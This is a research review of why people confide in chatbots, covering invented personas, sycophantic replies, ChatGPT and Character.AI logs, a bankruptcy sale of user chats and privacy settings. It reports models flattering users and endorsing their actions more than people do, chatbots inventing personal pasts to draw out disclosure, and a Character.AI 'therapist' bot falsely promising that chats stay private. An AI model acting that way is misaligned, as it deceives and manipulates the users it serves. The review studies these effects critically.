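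*Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* traces research on reciprocity with machines back at least to Youngme Moon's *Intimate Exchanges* (2000), which found that people disclosed more to a computer after it had disclosed something to them. In 2020, Yi-Chieh Lee and colleagues reported in *I Hear You, I Feel You* that users also disclosed more to a chatbot when it made disclosures of its own. The benefits depended on whether the chatbot's remarks seemed relevant and appropriate.

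The persona study tested relevance directly. Users described a career worry, GPT-4o invented five people who had faced something similar, and each user chose one to talk to. Users' replies were deeply personal 62 per cent of the time after deeply personal messages from the chatbot and 25 per cent of the time after its other messages. Another version of the chatbot had no life story and made only general remarks such as "I've felt that too". With that version the figures were 43 and 45 per cent, so there was no sign of reciprocity.

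Users had just picked the chatbot's life story from a menu of five, so most presumably knew it was made up. But the 62 and 25 per cent figures are for different moments within conversations, and the researchers did not choose those moments at random. A chatbot is more likely to bring up its invented past when the user is already talking about personal matters.

It is also unclear whether users disclosed more overall. When the chatbot had no persona and did not confide, 38 per cent of users' replies were deeply personal, compared with 25 per cent of replies to the persona's less personal messages. The persona would have had to confide deeply in more than about a third of its turns for its users to disclose deeply more often in total. If it confided less than that, it changed when people opened up but did not make them do so more often.

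### Confidences that ring false

A chatbot's self-disclosure can also make people like and trust it less. In *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, Jang, Lee and Song (2026) had 193 Korean students take part in a scripted session with an AI counsellor called Cure, which appeared either as a faceless robot or as a photograph of a woman. When Cure discussed a problem such as academic stress, it gave plain facts, recounted a painful experience that someone had told it about, or described the experience as its own. The table shows how close participants felt to Cure.

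| Average intimacy, from 1 to 7 | Facts only | Someone else's experience | Its own experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 3.25 | 4.21 | 3.45 |
| Photograph of a woman | 2.90 | 3.35 | 4.11 |

With the photograph, participants felt closest to Cure when it claimed the pain as its own. With the robot, they felt closer when Cure told someone else's story than when it gave facts, but almost all of that gain disappeared when Cure claimed the pain as its own. Trust, which here meant confidence in Cure's competence, followed a similar but weaker pattern. With the photograph, it rose from 3.19 for facts to 4.26 for Cure's own experience. With the robot, it was 4.37 for someone else's experience and 3.60 for Cure's own, though no single comparison for the robot was significant after correction. Participants did not find the robot's disclosures inappropriate, so that can't explain the drop. Jang and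 colleagues argue that people believe machines lack feelings, and that a deep disclosure from an obvious machine clashes with that belief.

The robot's high score for the second-hand story is the least reliable in the table. It comes from 31 people, after the researchers removed another 21 from that group alone because many unusual responses arrived within a short period. The study was not preregistered. Participants answered Cure by choosing from prewritten replies, so the study doesn't show whether they would have confided more. Most assistants have neither a robot's picture nor a woman's, and Jang and colleagues did not test that case.

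Still, the version that worked best for the robot was also the most believable one for a machine, because software can pass on what others have told it but cannot have suffered through an exam. Similarly, in the bachelor's thesis *Designing Mental Health Chatbots* (Shan, 2025), people's willingness to disclose fell more after a chatbot claimed to have felt overwhelmed during exams than after one claimed to have seen many students feel overwhelmed. This is weak evidence because participants were playing a fictional student, the main ratings of disclosure did not differ significantly, and the thesis describes its design in two incompatible ways.

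Jang and colleagues also review earlier failures. In one study, a chatbot's deep disclosures did not create intimacy, and its human-like emotion unsettled some users. In another, a chatbot that talked about itself without offering emotional support was counterproductive for reducing stress. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, participants became most attached to a moderately relationship-seeking model and less attached to the most extreme one. They suggest that the extreme model's displays of emotion and claims of lived experience went further than people would accept from a machine.

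People therefore seem to reciprocate disclosure to some extent even when they know their partner has no life to reveal. Those who chose an invented persona still tended to respond to its disclosures with their own. In the trials by Kleinert and colleagues, labelling a partner as an AI did not change the share of disclosing words in people's answers. Both results make sense if people take a disclosure as a hint about what they may say themselves. The trust that people give someone who has taken a risk carries over to chatbots less reliably, and may depend on a human face that makes the risk look real.

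A direct test would compare how much users disclose after reading a story told as the chatbot's own experience, the same story told as an anonymous person's experience, or a plain question on the same subject. If users disclosed equally in all three conditions, presenting the story as the chatbot's own would not be increasing disclosure.

Some users like that a chatbot has no life of its own. In the experiment by Cox and colleagues, several people felt less close to the chatbot because its feelings were not real or because it told them nothing about itself. But another was glad to talk to someone without many problems, and wrote, "I didn't feel like a burden". A chatbot that invents troubles to encourage users to confide in it loses that advantage. The man with the hidden debts, for example, may find it easier to tell a chatbot that has never been in debt.

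## Do warmth and agreement deepen disclosure over repeated use?

A chatbot has no debts of its own to share, but its replies can still encourage the man to say more about his. He mentions one loan, the chatbot responds kindly and takes his side, and he mentions another. This process is feedback, the least tested part of the hyperpersonal model.

In a feedback loop, the user's disclosure changes the model's replies, and the changed replies lead the user to disclose more than they otherwise would. Rising disclosure alone doesn't show that this is happening, because in the five-day experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, people disclosed more from session to session even when the chatbot kept nothing from earlier sessions.

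A feedback loop between warm replies and disclosure can also have little effect. The hyperpersonal model predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. Suppose one extra disclosure warms the replies enough to prompt another 0.3 disclosures on average. Those prompt another 0.09, and so on, until the total, including the first disclosure, levels off at about 1.43. Disclosure would keep climbing only if each extra disclosure prompted at least one more.

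### The same message after different histories

The first link almost certainly exists, because a model generates each reply from the conversation so far. How the replies change, and for how long, is less obvious. This is hard to study in real conversations because people who confide more may also talk for longer and about different subjects. Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Small Talk*, therefore had a language model write the user's side. It played 42 invented users, each with a topic such as career or family and a vulnerability such as fear of abandonment. A second model checked that each message had the intended depth, on a scale from public facts through preferences and personal meaning to emotional vulnerability.

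The simulated users reached the same depth by different routes. For instance, one moved step by step to the deepest level, while another stayed there throughout. The researchers then added the same message to both conversations and compared the replies. They tested four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on 26 measures of behaviour. The replies differed significantly in 119 of 832 comparisons, or 14.3 per cent. Framing, meaning whether the model accepts or challenges the user's view of the situation, differed most often, in 18 of 32 comparisons. Three of the four models also helped score the replies, which is not ideal but shouldn't favour one history over another.

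In one pair of conversations, the user wrote about concentrating on work and climbing. After the conversation that became vulnerable gradually, Qwen3-32B called this "a really smart and protective way to manage your energy". After the one that had been vulnerable throughout, it called the same behaviour a "shield" against what the user was really feeling. In this pair, the more challenging reply followed the more revealing conversation. The hyperpersonal model's feedback depends on replies that confirm how the user presents himself, so a change in framing could strengthen or weaken that feedback. Real users might find the second reply perceptive or presumptuous, but none took part.

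The amount of vulnerable conversation seemed to matter more than the deepest single confession. When the researchers varied depth together with the time spent at depth, 20.4 per cent of comparisons differed. When they varied only the depth or position of the deepest message, 1 to 2 per cent differed. Of 38 differences present just after a spell of deep disclosure, 30 remained after four shallow messages, though the typical difference had shrunk to 58 per cent of its original size. One simulated user had described panic attacks and then moved on to timetables. When this user mentioned having to find the rubric for a project, GPT-5.6 Sol advised them to stop if searching set off another attack.

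Kwok and colleagues also compared eight models with human emotional supporters from an existing set of conversations. The models were more validating and agreeable overall. For several behaviours, they differed from people most consistently when the other person moved from deep disclosure to shallower disclosure. For example, one human supporter reassured someone about a test and then asked what the score was. GPT-4.1 responded to a remark about a tight budget with practical encouragement early in a conversation, but it responded to a similar remark with comfort after the person had shared something vulnerable.

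This is good evidence for the first link within a single conversation. It shows that users' earlier disclosures change the chatbot's later replies, but not that they make those replies more inviting. Kwok and colleagues leave open whether the changed replies affect what users disclose next.

### Agreement, trust and coming back

Sycophantic replies could plausibly invite more disclosure. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. The models also judged the writer not at fault in 51 per cent of Reddit posts where other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

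The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. They instructed one version of the model to treat the participant's behaviour as reasonable and another to treat it as unreasonable. The agreeing version scored 8 per cent higher than the disagreeing one on trust in its performance, 9 per cent higher on trust in its morals, and 13 per cent higher on how likely participants were to use it again for similar questions. Participants who talked to the agreeing version were also surer that they had been right and less willing to make amends.

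Those differences may come as much from criticism as from flattery, because the comparison model's replies were critical of how people had behaved. The experiment also provides little evidence about disclosure, since Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose fairly low-stakes conflicts to limit distress and sensitive disclosures. Someone who intends to come back will have more chances to confide, but may instead ask about impersonal things such as recipes.

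The effect of agreement on trust also depends on warmth. In a companion experiment, 804 people read a single AI reply to an imagined conflict, written in either a machine-like or a friendly tone. The study's coefficients imply that agreement raised moral trust by about 0.6 points when the tone was machine-like and by almost nothing when it was friendly. Replies that disagreed seem to have gained some of the same trust when their tone was friendly. A developer could therefore make a chatbot less sycophantic without losing all the trust that agreement brings.

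Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, used a fairer comparison and followed people for longer. Over three weeks, 1,364 US adults either had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o or, in a control group, used no AI. The neutral version presented several perspectives, and a second pass removed any leftover validation. People who used the sycophantic version felt more understood from the start, and this feeling rose more steeply for them than for people who used the neutral version.

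The software wiped the chat history after every conversation, so the model could not respond to what people had revealed the week before. The growth must have come from the users, who may have learned how to get good replies or formed a more favourable picture of the chatbot. Such idealisation could produce the growth without a feedback loop between sessions. Users of the neutral version also came to feel slightly more understood, so agreement can't be the whole explanation.

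This upward trend contrasts with the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, in which people felt less understood each week. Perhaps relationship-seeking models' displays of affection lose their appeal faster than agreement does, but the studies also differed in country, topics and underlying model.

By the end of the three weeks, people using the sycophantic version were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. In a separate test, 500 people briefly tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

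None of these results measures disclosure, but there is some indication in another result from Ibrahim and colleagues that agreement could reduce it. After one conversation with a sycophantic model, people felt more strongly that they had already talked their situation through enough, by 0.26 standard deviations. The researchers asked about this in relation to a friend, partner or relative. If the same feeling applies to the chatbot, a reply that takes the man's side might make him less likely to say more about his debts.

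### Being understood without being cared for

Warm replies make people feel closer to a chatbot. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), closeness rose by 0.76 points from the least warm version of a model to the warmest, and by 0.41 points from the least competent to the most competent. In *Can humans feel connected to AI* (2026), Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva studied how such closeness forms, drawing on the idea of perceived responsiveness, the sense that a partner understands, validates and cares about what a person has said.

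In the first experiment, 163 people in Italy chatted by text for eight minutes with a warm, a factual or a default version of a chatbot. *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the warm version produced more closeness and satisfaction, while the default version did about as well as the factual one. In the second experiment, 158 people answered either small-talk questions or increasingly personal ones from a warm or a factual chatbot. Personal questions led people to disclose more. Those who disclosed more found the chatbot more responsive, and those who found it responsive felt closer to it.

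Telari and colleagues randomly assigned the questions and the chatbot's style, but not how much people disclosed or how responsive the chatbot seemed to them, so the order of those two steps is partly an assumption. The chain also runs only from disclosure to closeness, while a loop requires closeness to increase disclosure too. *Self-disclosure and liking in computer-mediated communication*, an experiment on text chat between people, gives some reason to doubt that closeness has this effect. The explanations people formed for a partner's disclosures led them to like the partner more, but not to disclose more in return.

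Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 people in the US about chatbots that had seemed empathic to them. Almost all regarded the empathy as programmed imitation, and most thought a chatbot could neither share their feelings nor care about them. Yet almost all said they told it more when it seemed empathic, including details of trauma and grief.

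Participants opened up mainly because they felt that the chatbot understood them. One said that it had recognised reasons for their feelings that they had not mentioned, which made them more willing to explain what had happened in the past. Another, who had lost her father, described how it recalled earlier conversations and told her that her reactions made sense. A third saw the lack of real empathy as an advantage because there was nobody to be embarrassed in front of, a reason that falls under the missing-context hypothesis.

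Some participants supplied more personal background because they expected more useful advice in return. This could sustain a loop without idealisation, in which a detailed account gets a better answer and the better answer makes the next detailed account seem worthwhile. The loop resembles the machine script, in which people enter private facts plainly because the result depends on them. By contrast, one participant whose chatbot responded to its own mistakes with sympathy rather than help said, "I felt they tried to manipulate me a little", and became less open.

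The interviews suggest how the second link might work, but not how common or strong it is. Cao and colleagues recruited only people who had already perceived empathy in a chatbot, which excluded anyone unmoved by warm replies. Participants also relied on memory to explain what had made them open up, and they could not know what they would have told a blunter chatbot.

### Three years of ChatGPT records

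If such a loop were common, people should disclose more over time in ordinary use. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, analysed conversations donated by 300 people who had requested their records under the EU's data protection law. Each had used ChatGPT for at least 90 days and had at least 100 conversations. The researchers used GPT-4o to classify each exchange by whether the person was using ChatGPT as an adviser, an assistant or a companion, and to mark any personal data in the person's message.

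Companion-like exchanges made up 14.2 per cent of the total, and more than 35 per cent of them contained personal data, compared with 18 to 20 per cent of the others. Several things also changed after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024.

| Measure | Before GPT-4o | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who disclosed some personal data in a month | 60–70% | Over 90% |
| Variety of personal data per participant (a diversity index) | About 1.2 | About 1.8 |
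| Participants who used ChatGPT as a companion in a month | About 40% | Nearly 70% |
| ChatGPT's messages that contained human-like language | About 30% | About 60% |
| Participants' messages that addressed ChatGPT like a person | 20–30% | 20–30% |
| Conversations in which the participant followed a suggestion from ChatGPT | About 11% | Almost 50% |

The gap in personal data between companion-like and other exchanges comes partly from how they were labelled, because a message about feeling low both contains personal data and makes an exchange look companion-like. Role-play accounted for 43 per cent of companion conversations, so some of the "personal data" may have belonged to invented characters. Personal data is also a broad category that includes locations and business projects. More than half of conversations about job searches and drafting emails contained it, and few of those users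 can have been seeking intimacy.

The share of people disclosing does grow over time, but heavier use could explain much of the growth. Suppose each message independently has a 22 per cent chance of containing personal data, which is the overall average. Someone who sends five messages in a month has a 71 per cent chance of disclosing something, and someone who sends ten has a 92 per cent chance. Actual messages are not independent, but the example shows that the share can rise steeply without anyone becoming more open. Karnam and colleagues also tracked change by calendar month, so the trend mixes the effect of longer use with the effects of new models, voice features and changing habits.

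One row of the table counts against mutual escalation, which should have changed both sides' language. ChatGPT's language became much more human-like, but the participants' language towards it did not. The measure is crude, though, because it relies on signs such as "you" and "please", which people can type to a chatbot out of habit.

Participants disclosed personal data in 26 per cent of exchanges when ChatGPT used human-like language and in 20 per cent when it did not. This fits the second link, but the effect could also run the other way, as when someone mentions an illness and the model answers with sympathy. About 60 per cent of conversations in which people followed a suggestion contained personal data, compared with about 40 per cent of those in which they declined one. Supplying information that ChatGPT had asked for counted as following a suggestion, so some of that difference follows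 from the definition. This also suggests a simpler explanation than warmth, which is that people disclose because the model asks them to. Newer models prompt users more often, and in the experiment by Schouten and colleagues, direct questions alone explained why strangers disclosed more by text.

### Who becomes a companion user

People who confide in a companion chatbot may have differed from other users before they started. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) surveyed 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI, a service offering chatbots with invented personalities. Only 11.8 per cent gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51 per cent described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "partner".

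Users with smaller social networks reported more self-disclosure to chatbots and were more likely to use them for companionship. Users who had been on the service longer also used it more intensively, which Zhang and colleagues describe as consistent with a reinforcement cycle in which use and engagement increase each other. But people who don't enjoy a service leave it, so long-standing users would be more engaged even if nobody's engagement had increased. The analysis of self-disclosure did not include length of use, so it does not show whether people confide more the longer they stay.

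Among those who gave companionship as their main reason, people who disclosed more reported lower well-being. Confiding might have made them unhappier, or unhappy people might have had more to confide. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes a 12-month study whose results suggest that lonely people sought companionship from chatbots and that this use may then have made them lonelier. The researchers could look for effects in both directions because they followed the same people over time, a design that would suit research on disclosure equally well.

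A fifth of Zhang and colleagues' participants, 237 people, also donated their chats, which contained 464,687 messages. Emotional and social support came up in 80.3 per cent of sessions, and the most revealing messages mentioned abuse, bereavement and suicidal thoughts. These figures may also include fiction. The supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* gives an example of emotional support in which a user asks a wise being for the strength to carry on a legacy during an ongoing conflict, which sounds more like a fantasy story than a personal disclosure.

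The donors were not typical even of Character.AI users, since they reported more self-disclosure and lower well-being than those who kept their chats private. The researchers adjusted for this with a Heckman model, which estimates how likely each person was to donate and corrects the results accordingly. They estimated this likelihood from length of use, gender, age and relationship status, but not from disclosure. The correction therefore depends on statistical assumptions to account for the difference in disclosure, which matters most here, and the chats probably overstate how much an ordinary user confides.

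### Looking for the whole loop

No study has yet shown the whole loop in real users, from disclosure to changed replies to further disclosure. Kwok and colleagues showed that disclosure changes replies, but only with simulated users. Cheng, Ibrahim and their colleagues changed the replies and measured trust or preference. Karnam and colleagues studied real disclosures and replies over nearly three years, but could not tell which caused which.

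Researchers could test the loop directly by breaking it for some users. One group would talk for several weeks to a chatbot whose warmth and agreement depended on what each user revealed. Each person in a second group would get the levels of warmth and agreement recorded for someone in the first group, regardless of their own disclosures. Both groups would therefore receive equally warm replies on average. If disclosure grew faster in the first group, the cause would be the connection between disclosure and reply, not warmth alone.

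Such a trial should report results for individual users as well as averages. Even if each extra disclosure leads to 0.3 further disclosures on average, it could lead to more than one in a few people, who would then keep disclosing until they had nothing left to tell. Phang and colleagues found that emotional signals increased for only a few of the heavy voice users they followed. A feedback loop of this kind could explain the increase, but so could difficult events in those users' lives that year.

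## Do users reckon with the company that holds the conversation?

Whatever a user tells a chatbot also reaches the company that runs it. The cues-filtered-out theories and the hyperpersonal model leave out that company because they describe only a sender and a receiver. Email providers have always been able, in principle, to read messages, but they were not the recipients. A chatbot is part of the provider's own service, so when the man types in the size of his debts, he tells the company and the chatbot at once.

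The chat window gives few signs that a company holds the conversation. It shows a name, perhaps a portrait, and replies addressed to the user alone. A chatbot user can feel unobserved, like the people in the experiment by Gratch and colleagues who thought that no human controlled the interviewer, even while the company stores the whole transcript. Overlooking the company is an obvious way for users to end up disclosing too much.

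But users over-disclose in this way only if they overlook the company and would change what they say if they kept it in mind. A woman who knows that the company stores her messages, and thinks the advice is worth it, isn't over-disclosing. Resignation is harder to classify. Someone who believes that companies already know everything about them understands who receives the information, but might say less if they thought holding back would make a difference.

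### Trusting the companion, doubting the company

*Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (Chiu and Foote, 2026) draws on interviews conducted in early 2025 with 15 adults who used companion chatbots, mostly Replika. It distinguishes horizontal privacy, which concerns the partner in a conversation, from vertical privacy, which concerns the institution behind it. Participants worried little about the chatbot as a partner because it doesn't know their friends and so can't gossip to them. Several were more willing to seek support from it than from anyone they knew. Participants had more doubts about the platform, and one said they worried more about the company than the technology.

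Some participants acted on these doubts. Four used false names and one set up a separate email address. Others withheld photos, surnames or social security numbers. Senders in the hyperpersonal model also choose what to reveal, but they want to be liked, whereas these users wanted to be hard to trace. The difference matters for the depth of disclosure, because someone who hides their name can still describe an affair in full.

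People who took precautions did not always distrust the company. One person who used a false name still trusted it to use the data wisely. Another, who withheld their full name and photos, assumed the company would keep a copy of anything they deleted. A third did not care much because they thought their data was probably unimportant. Chiu and Foote link some users' lack of precautions to privacy cynicism, the belief that losing control of personal data is largely unavoidable, which makes protecting it seem pointless.

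These interviews count against the idea that users don't know about the company. They are weaker evidence of what people have in mind as they type, because the interviewers asked who had access to participants' data, a question that would make anyone think of the company. One participant said that a friendly companion made it easy to "overshare, especially by mistake", which is the closest the study comes to evidence of over-disclosure. The remark fits the missing-context hypothesis, since people can know that a company keeps their messages and still stop thinking about it during a warm conversation. With 15 active users, some of them recruited from a Replika forum, the study can't show how common any of this is. It also left out people who had quit over privacy.

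### Health details in ChatGPT's logs and memory

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (September 2026) examined complete ChatGPT histories that users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated in February 2026. After dropping the lightest users, the researchers had 179,057 conversations from 1,057 people. They used a language model, Llama 3.3, to look for personal health information and score the privacy risk.

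About 21 per cent of the conversations contained such information, much of it mild. In roughly 40 per cent of these cases, the main disclosure was an age, gender or occupation that gave context to a question, and in another quarter it was a habit such as diet or exercise. About 3.6 per cent of all conversations, or some 6,500, carried a high or extreme risk, for example because the user named a clinic or described a stigmatised condition.

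These figures could be too high or too low. The researchers told the model to treat any symptom as the user's own unless the user said otherwise, so a father asking about his son's rash may count as disclosing a symptom of his own. On the other hand, software had already removed names and places before the model scored the risk, and people with a lot to hide may not have donated their histories.

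The researchers also examined 7,051 notes that ChatGPT's memory had saved about 766 of these users. Only 4.64 per cent followed a message in which the user asked ChatGPT to remember something. The researchers contrast this with OpenAI's statement on its help page that users were in control of what ChatGPT remembered. But screenshots in the paper's appendix show that OpenAI had also told users ChatGPT might save details unasked, so a careful reader could have known about the practice. In the same screenshots, OpenAI says it had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information proactively, which is harder to reconcile with the 256 high-risk notes the researchers found.

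The paper further argues that memory disproportionately keeps the riskiest health details. Its own figures don't support this.

| | Conversations | Saved notes |
|---|---|---|
| Contained personal health information, judging by the risk score | 21% | 18% |
| High or extreme privacy risk | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Symptoms, as a share of health disclosures | 16.0% | 4.3% |
| Stigmatised conditions, as a share of health disclosures | 8.1% | 4.7% |

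The paper's main figure for the notes is 41 per cent rather than 18 because the model often put a note in a health category but also gave it the score that means "no personal health data". The share of high-risk material was the same in the notes as in the conversations, whichever figure is right.

A better reason for concern is that software can change a statement's meaning when it turns the statement into a note. In a reworded example from the paper, a question about a cough became a record that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". Similarly, if the warehouse worker mentions that she drank before work during one bad fortnight, the assistant might record that she drinks before work, without noting that it lasted only a fortnight.

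None of this shows that users over-disclosed, because the researchers did not ask them what they knew or expected. The researchers cite earlier work in which most users assumed that sensitive details stay within a single chat. That assumption would be a misunderstanding, but correcting it might not have changed what these users typed.

### What users get in return

Many of these users had good reasons to share personal details. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* describes crowded public clinics, too few doctors and high fees in the countries it covers. A person there who gives their age and symptoms will usually get a more useful answer than one who asks in general terms. Similarly, safe advice about cutting down on drinking depends on how much the warehouse worker drinks, but telling the assistant also gives that information to the company that holds the conversation.

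Confiding can also help in itself, as it did for people who talked about their feelings in Ho, Hancock and Miner's experiment. One of Chiu and Foote's participants valued having someone to talk to without burdening friends. Their participants also saw sharing personal details as a way to get better conversations and more support, much as some of Cao and colleagues' interviewees did.

Chiu and Foote conclude that people who worry about privacy and confide anyway are not irrational, because they weigh support they are sure to get now against an abstract risk later. This seems right as a description of how people decide, but deciding well requires a rough idea of the risk. Users know from last week's conversation how much a chatbot's support helps them, but they have almost nothing from which to estimate how much a stored confession might harm them in five years. In the autumn of 2026, users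 of one service saw unusually clearly what can happen to their messages.

### Character.AI's users as an asset

Character.AI, the service that Zhang and colleagues studied, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats*, 2026). After Disney took on much of its engineering talent and some of its intellectual property, the main asset left for creditors was its archive of every user conversation, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). Developers can use long, candid conversations to train chatbots that sound more human, and these conversations are hard to anonymise.

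On 14 November the company chose an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had been incorporated the day before. The bidder offered $10 million in cash. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reported that the proposed agreement did not require the buyer to keep existing privacy protections and did not restrict how it could use the data or pass it on. The company wanted to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge made it reveal that the backer was an investment firm called Octave Advisors (Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

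The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia filed an objection on 23 November. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) sets out their case. The archive covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. It linked each chat to a profile and an IP address, and also to a risk score if the company had flagged the user. The buyer could have resold the data and would not have had to honour requests to delete it. The attorneys general asked the court to reject these terms and to keep children's chats and other sensitive data out of any sale.

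Smirks and Pangs won the December auction with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer. It said that user information moves with the platform so that people can keep using their accounts, characters and chat histories. The accounts and data of under-18s do not move. As of 5 December, the sale still needed court approval, with a hearing due on 7 and 8 December.

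Reading the privacy policy would not have prepared users for the transfer. The policy included the words "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", yet the company argued in court that it allowed the transfer. A US Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies called the policy "ambiguous", according to Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026). One of Chiu and Foote's participants had researched a companion service's privacy rules from the first day and felt comfortable with them. Such research would have done little to protect Character.AI users under the first proposed agreement, because the new owner could have dropped the rules. Another participant felt safe sharing any text, believing nobody could trace it back to them, but chats stored with an IP address are easier to trace than this participant assumed.

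A chatbot can also mislead users directly about the company. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) describes how two consumer groups tested a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist. It told them, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." A language model can produce that sentence however the company handles the conversation. A user who confided something because of that promise is the clearest case of over-disclosure in this episode, because the conversation itself created the false belief about who would receive the information.

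For everyone else, the sale is weaker evidence. It shows a consequence that few users can have foreseen, but not how many would have written less if they had foreseen it. Some of the archive is fiction, and there is no sign so far that anyone has misused it. Some users may even be relieved, since several of Chiu and Foote's participants worried more about a platform losing their conversations than about it collecting too much. If the court had ordered the company to erase every adult's chats, the order would have protected users' secrets but also erased the shared history that made the companion theirs.

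Excluding under-18s removes the most troubling part of the sale, though perhaps not completely. Teenagers who gave a false date of birth may be in the archive as adults. The attorneys general also wanted to protect chats that users wrote as minors, and an exclusion based on a user's present age would not cover what a 19-year-old typed at 16.

### What the settings do

Assistants have settings that limit what the company keeps, but cautious users usually have to change the defaults. In early November 2026, Google by default stored the Gemini conversations of adults with personal accounts and used them for training, according to *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026). Human reviewers read some of these conversations, and Google kept the reviewed ones for up to three years. Users who feel that no person will see what they write are therefore sometimes mistaken.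 They could keep conversations out of training by turning off the storage setting or opening a temporary chat, though Google still held those conversations for 72 hours.

Later that month, Google announced that users would be able to opt out of training without losing their history (McNeal, 2026, *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training*). But under the same update, Google keeps the chats of people who turn their history off, who include some of its most careful users, for around two months, about twenty times as long as before.

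*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* reports that OpenAI had also changed the default view of ChatGPT's memory by September 2026, from a list of separate notes to a summary, although users could switch back. Someone who wants to remove one fact about her drinking would find a list easier to check. But even a complete list would show only a little of what the company holds. The study found 256 high-risk notes but some 6,500 high-risk conversations, partly because some users had apparently turned memory off. A user who finds nothing about her drinking in the notes and concludes that OpenAI has no record of it would probably be wrong.

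The paper describes Claude, Anthropic's assistant, as relying mainly on files and instructions that users manage themselves. Its source is a study of Claude Code, a programming tool, so the study is poor evidence about the assistant people confide in.

Little is known about whether any of these controls changes what people disclose. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, asked 354 people in the US who used chatbots for emotional support about nine controls. Participants liked being able to delete conversations best, but doubted that the system would really delete them. They only partly understood training opt-outs and processing on the user's own device, which is the only control that keeps the text from reaching the company. People in distress found extra login checks too much trouble.

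Kwesi and colleagues measured how willing people were to engage and how protected they felt, but not what they revealed. Cox and colleagues came closer to measuring disclosure. Their chatbot promised to forget, which made some people more comfortable disclosing but did not lead them to write significantly more. If privacy controls do turn out to increase disclosure, that will be good only where the company honors them. A delete button that reassures people while the company keeps a copy would increase over-disclosure.

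### Warnings at the moment of disclosure

A setting doesn't help someone who has forgotten that the company exists. Chiu and Foote therefore recommend warnings at the points where people disclose most, worded to suit the relationship, and limits on chatbots' repeated assurances of privacy. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* proposes a short notice whenever the assistant saves a health detail, with buttons to undo or edit it. ChatGPT had a notice for updated memories, but it appeared only some of the time when the researchers tried it.

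The missing-context hypothesis predicts that such reminders will make people hold back, because they make people aware of an audience again. *Digital Confessions* is consistent with this prediction, since it found that how anonymous people felt affected how intimately they disclosed. But holding back isn't always an improvement, just as AI labels that lower trust don't necessarily make it better calibrated. The warehouse worker loses nothing if a warning leads her to leave out her employer's name, but if it leads her to leave out how much she drinks, the advice she gets could hurt her.

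Software on her device could make that distinction for her. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* suggests a small model that replaces identifying details with placeholders before the message leaves the phone. It could remove the name of the warehouse but keep the mention of the four drinks. It would work less well for someone whose job, town and illness together identify them, because the assistant may need all three to give a useful answer.
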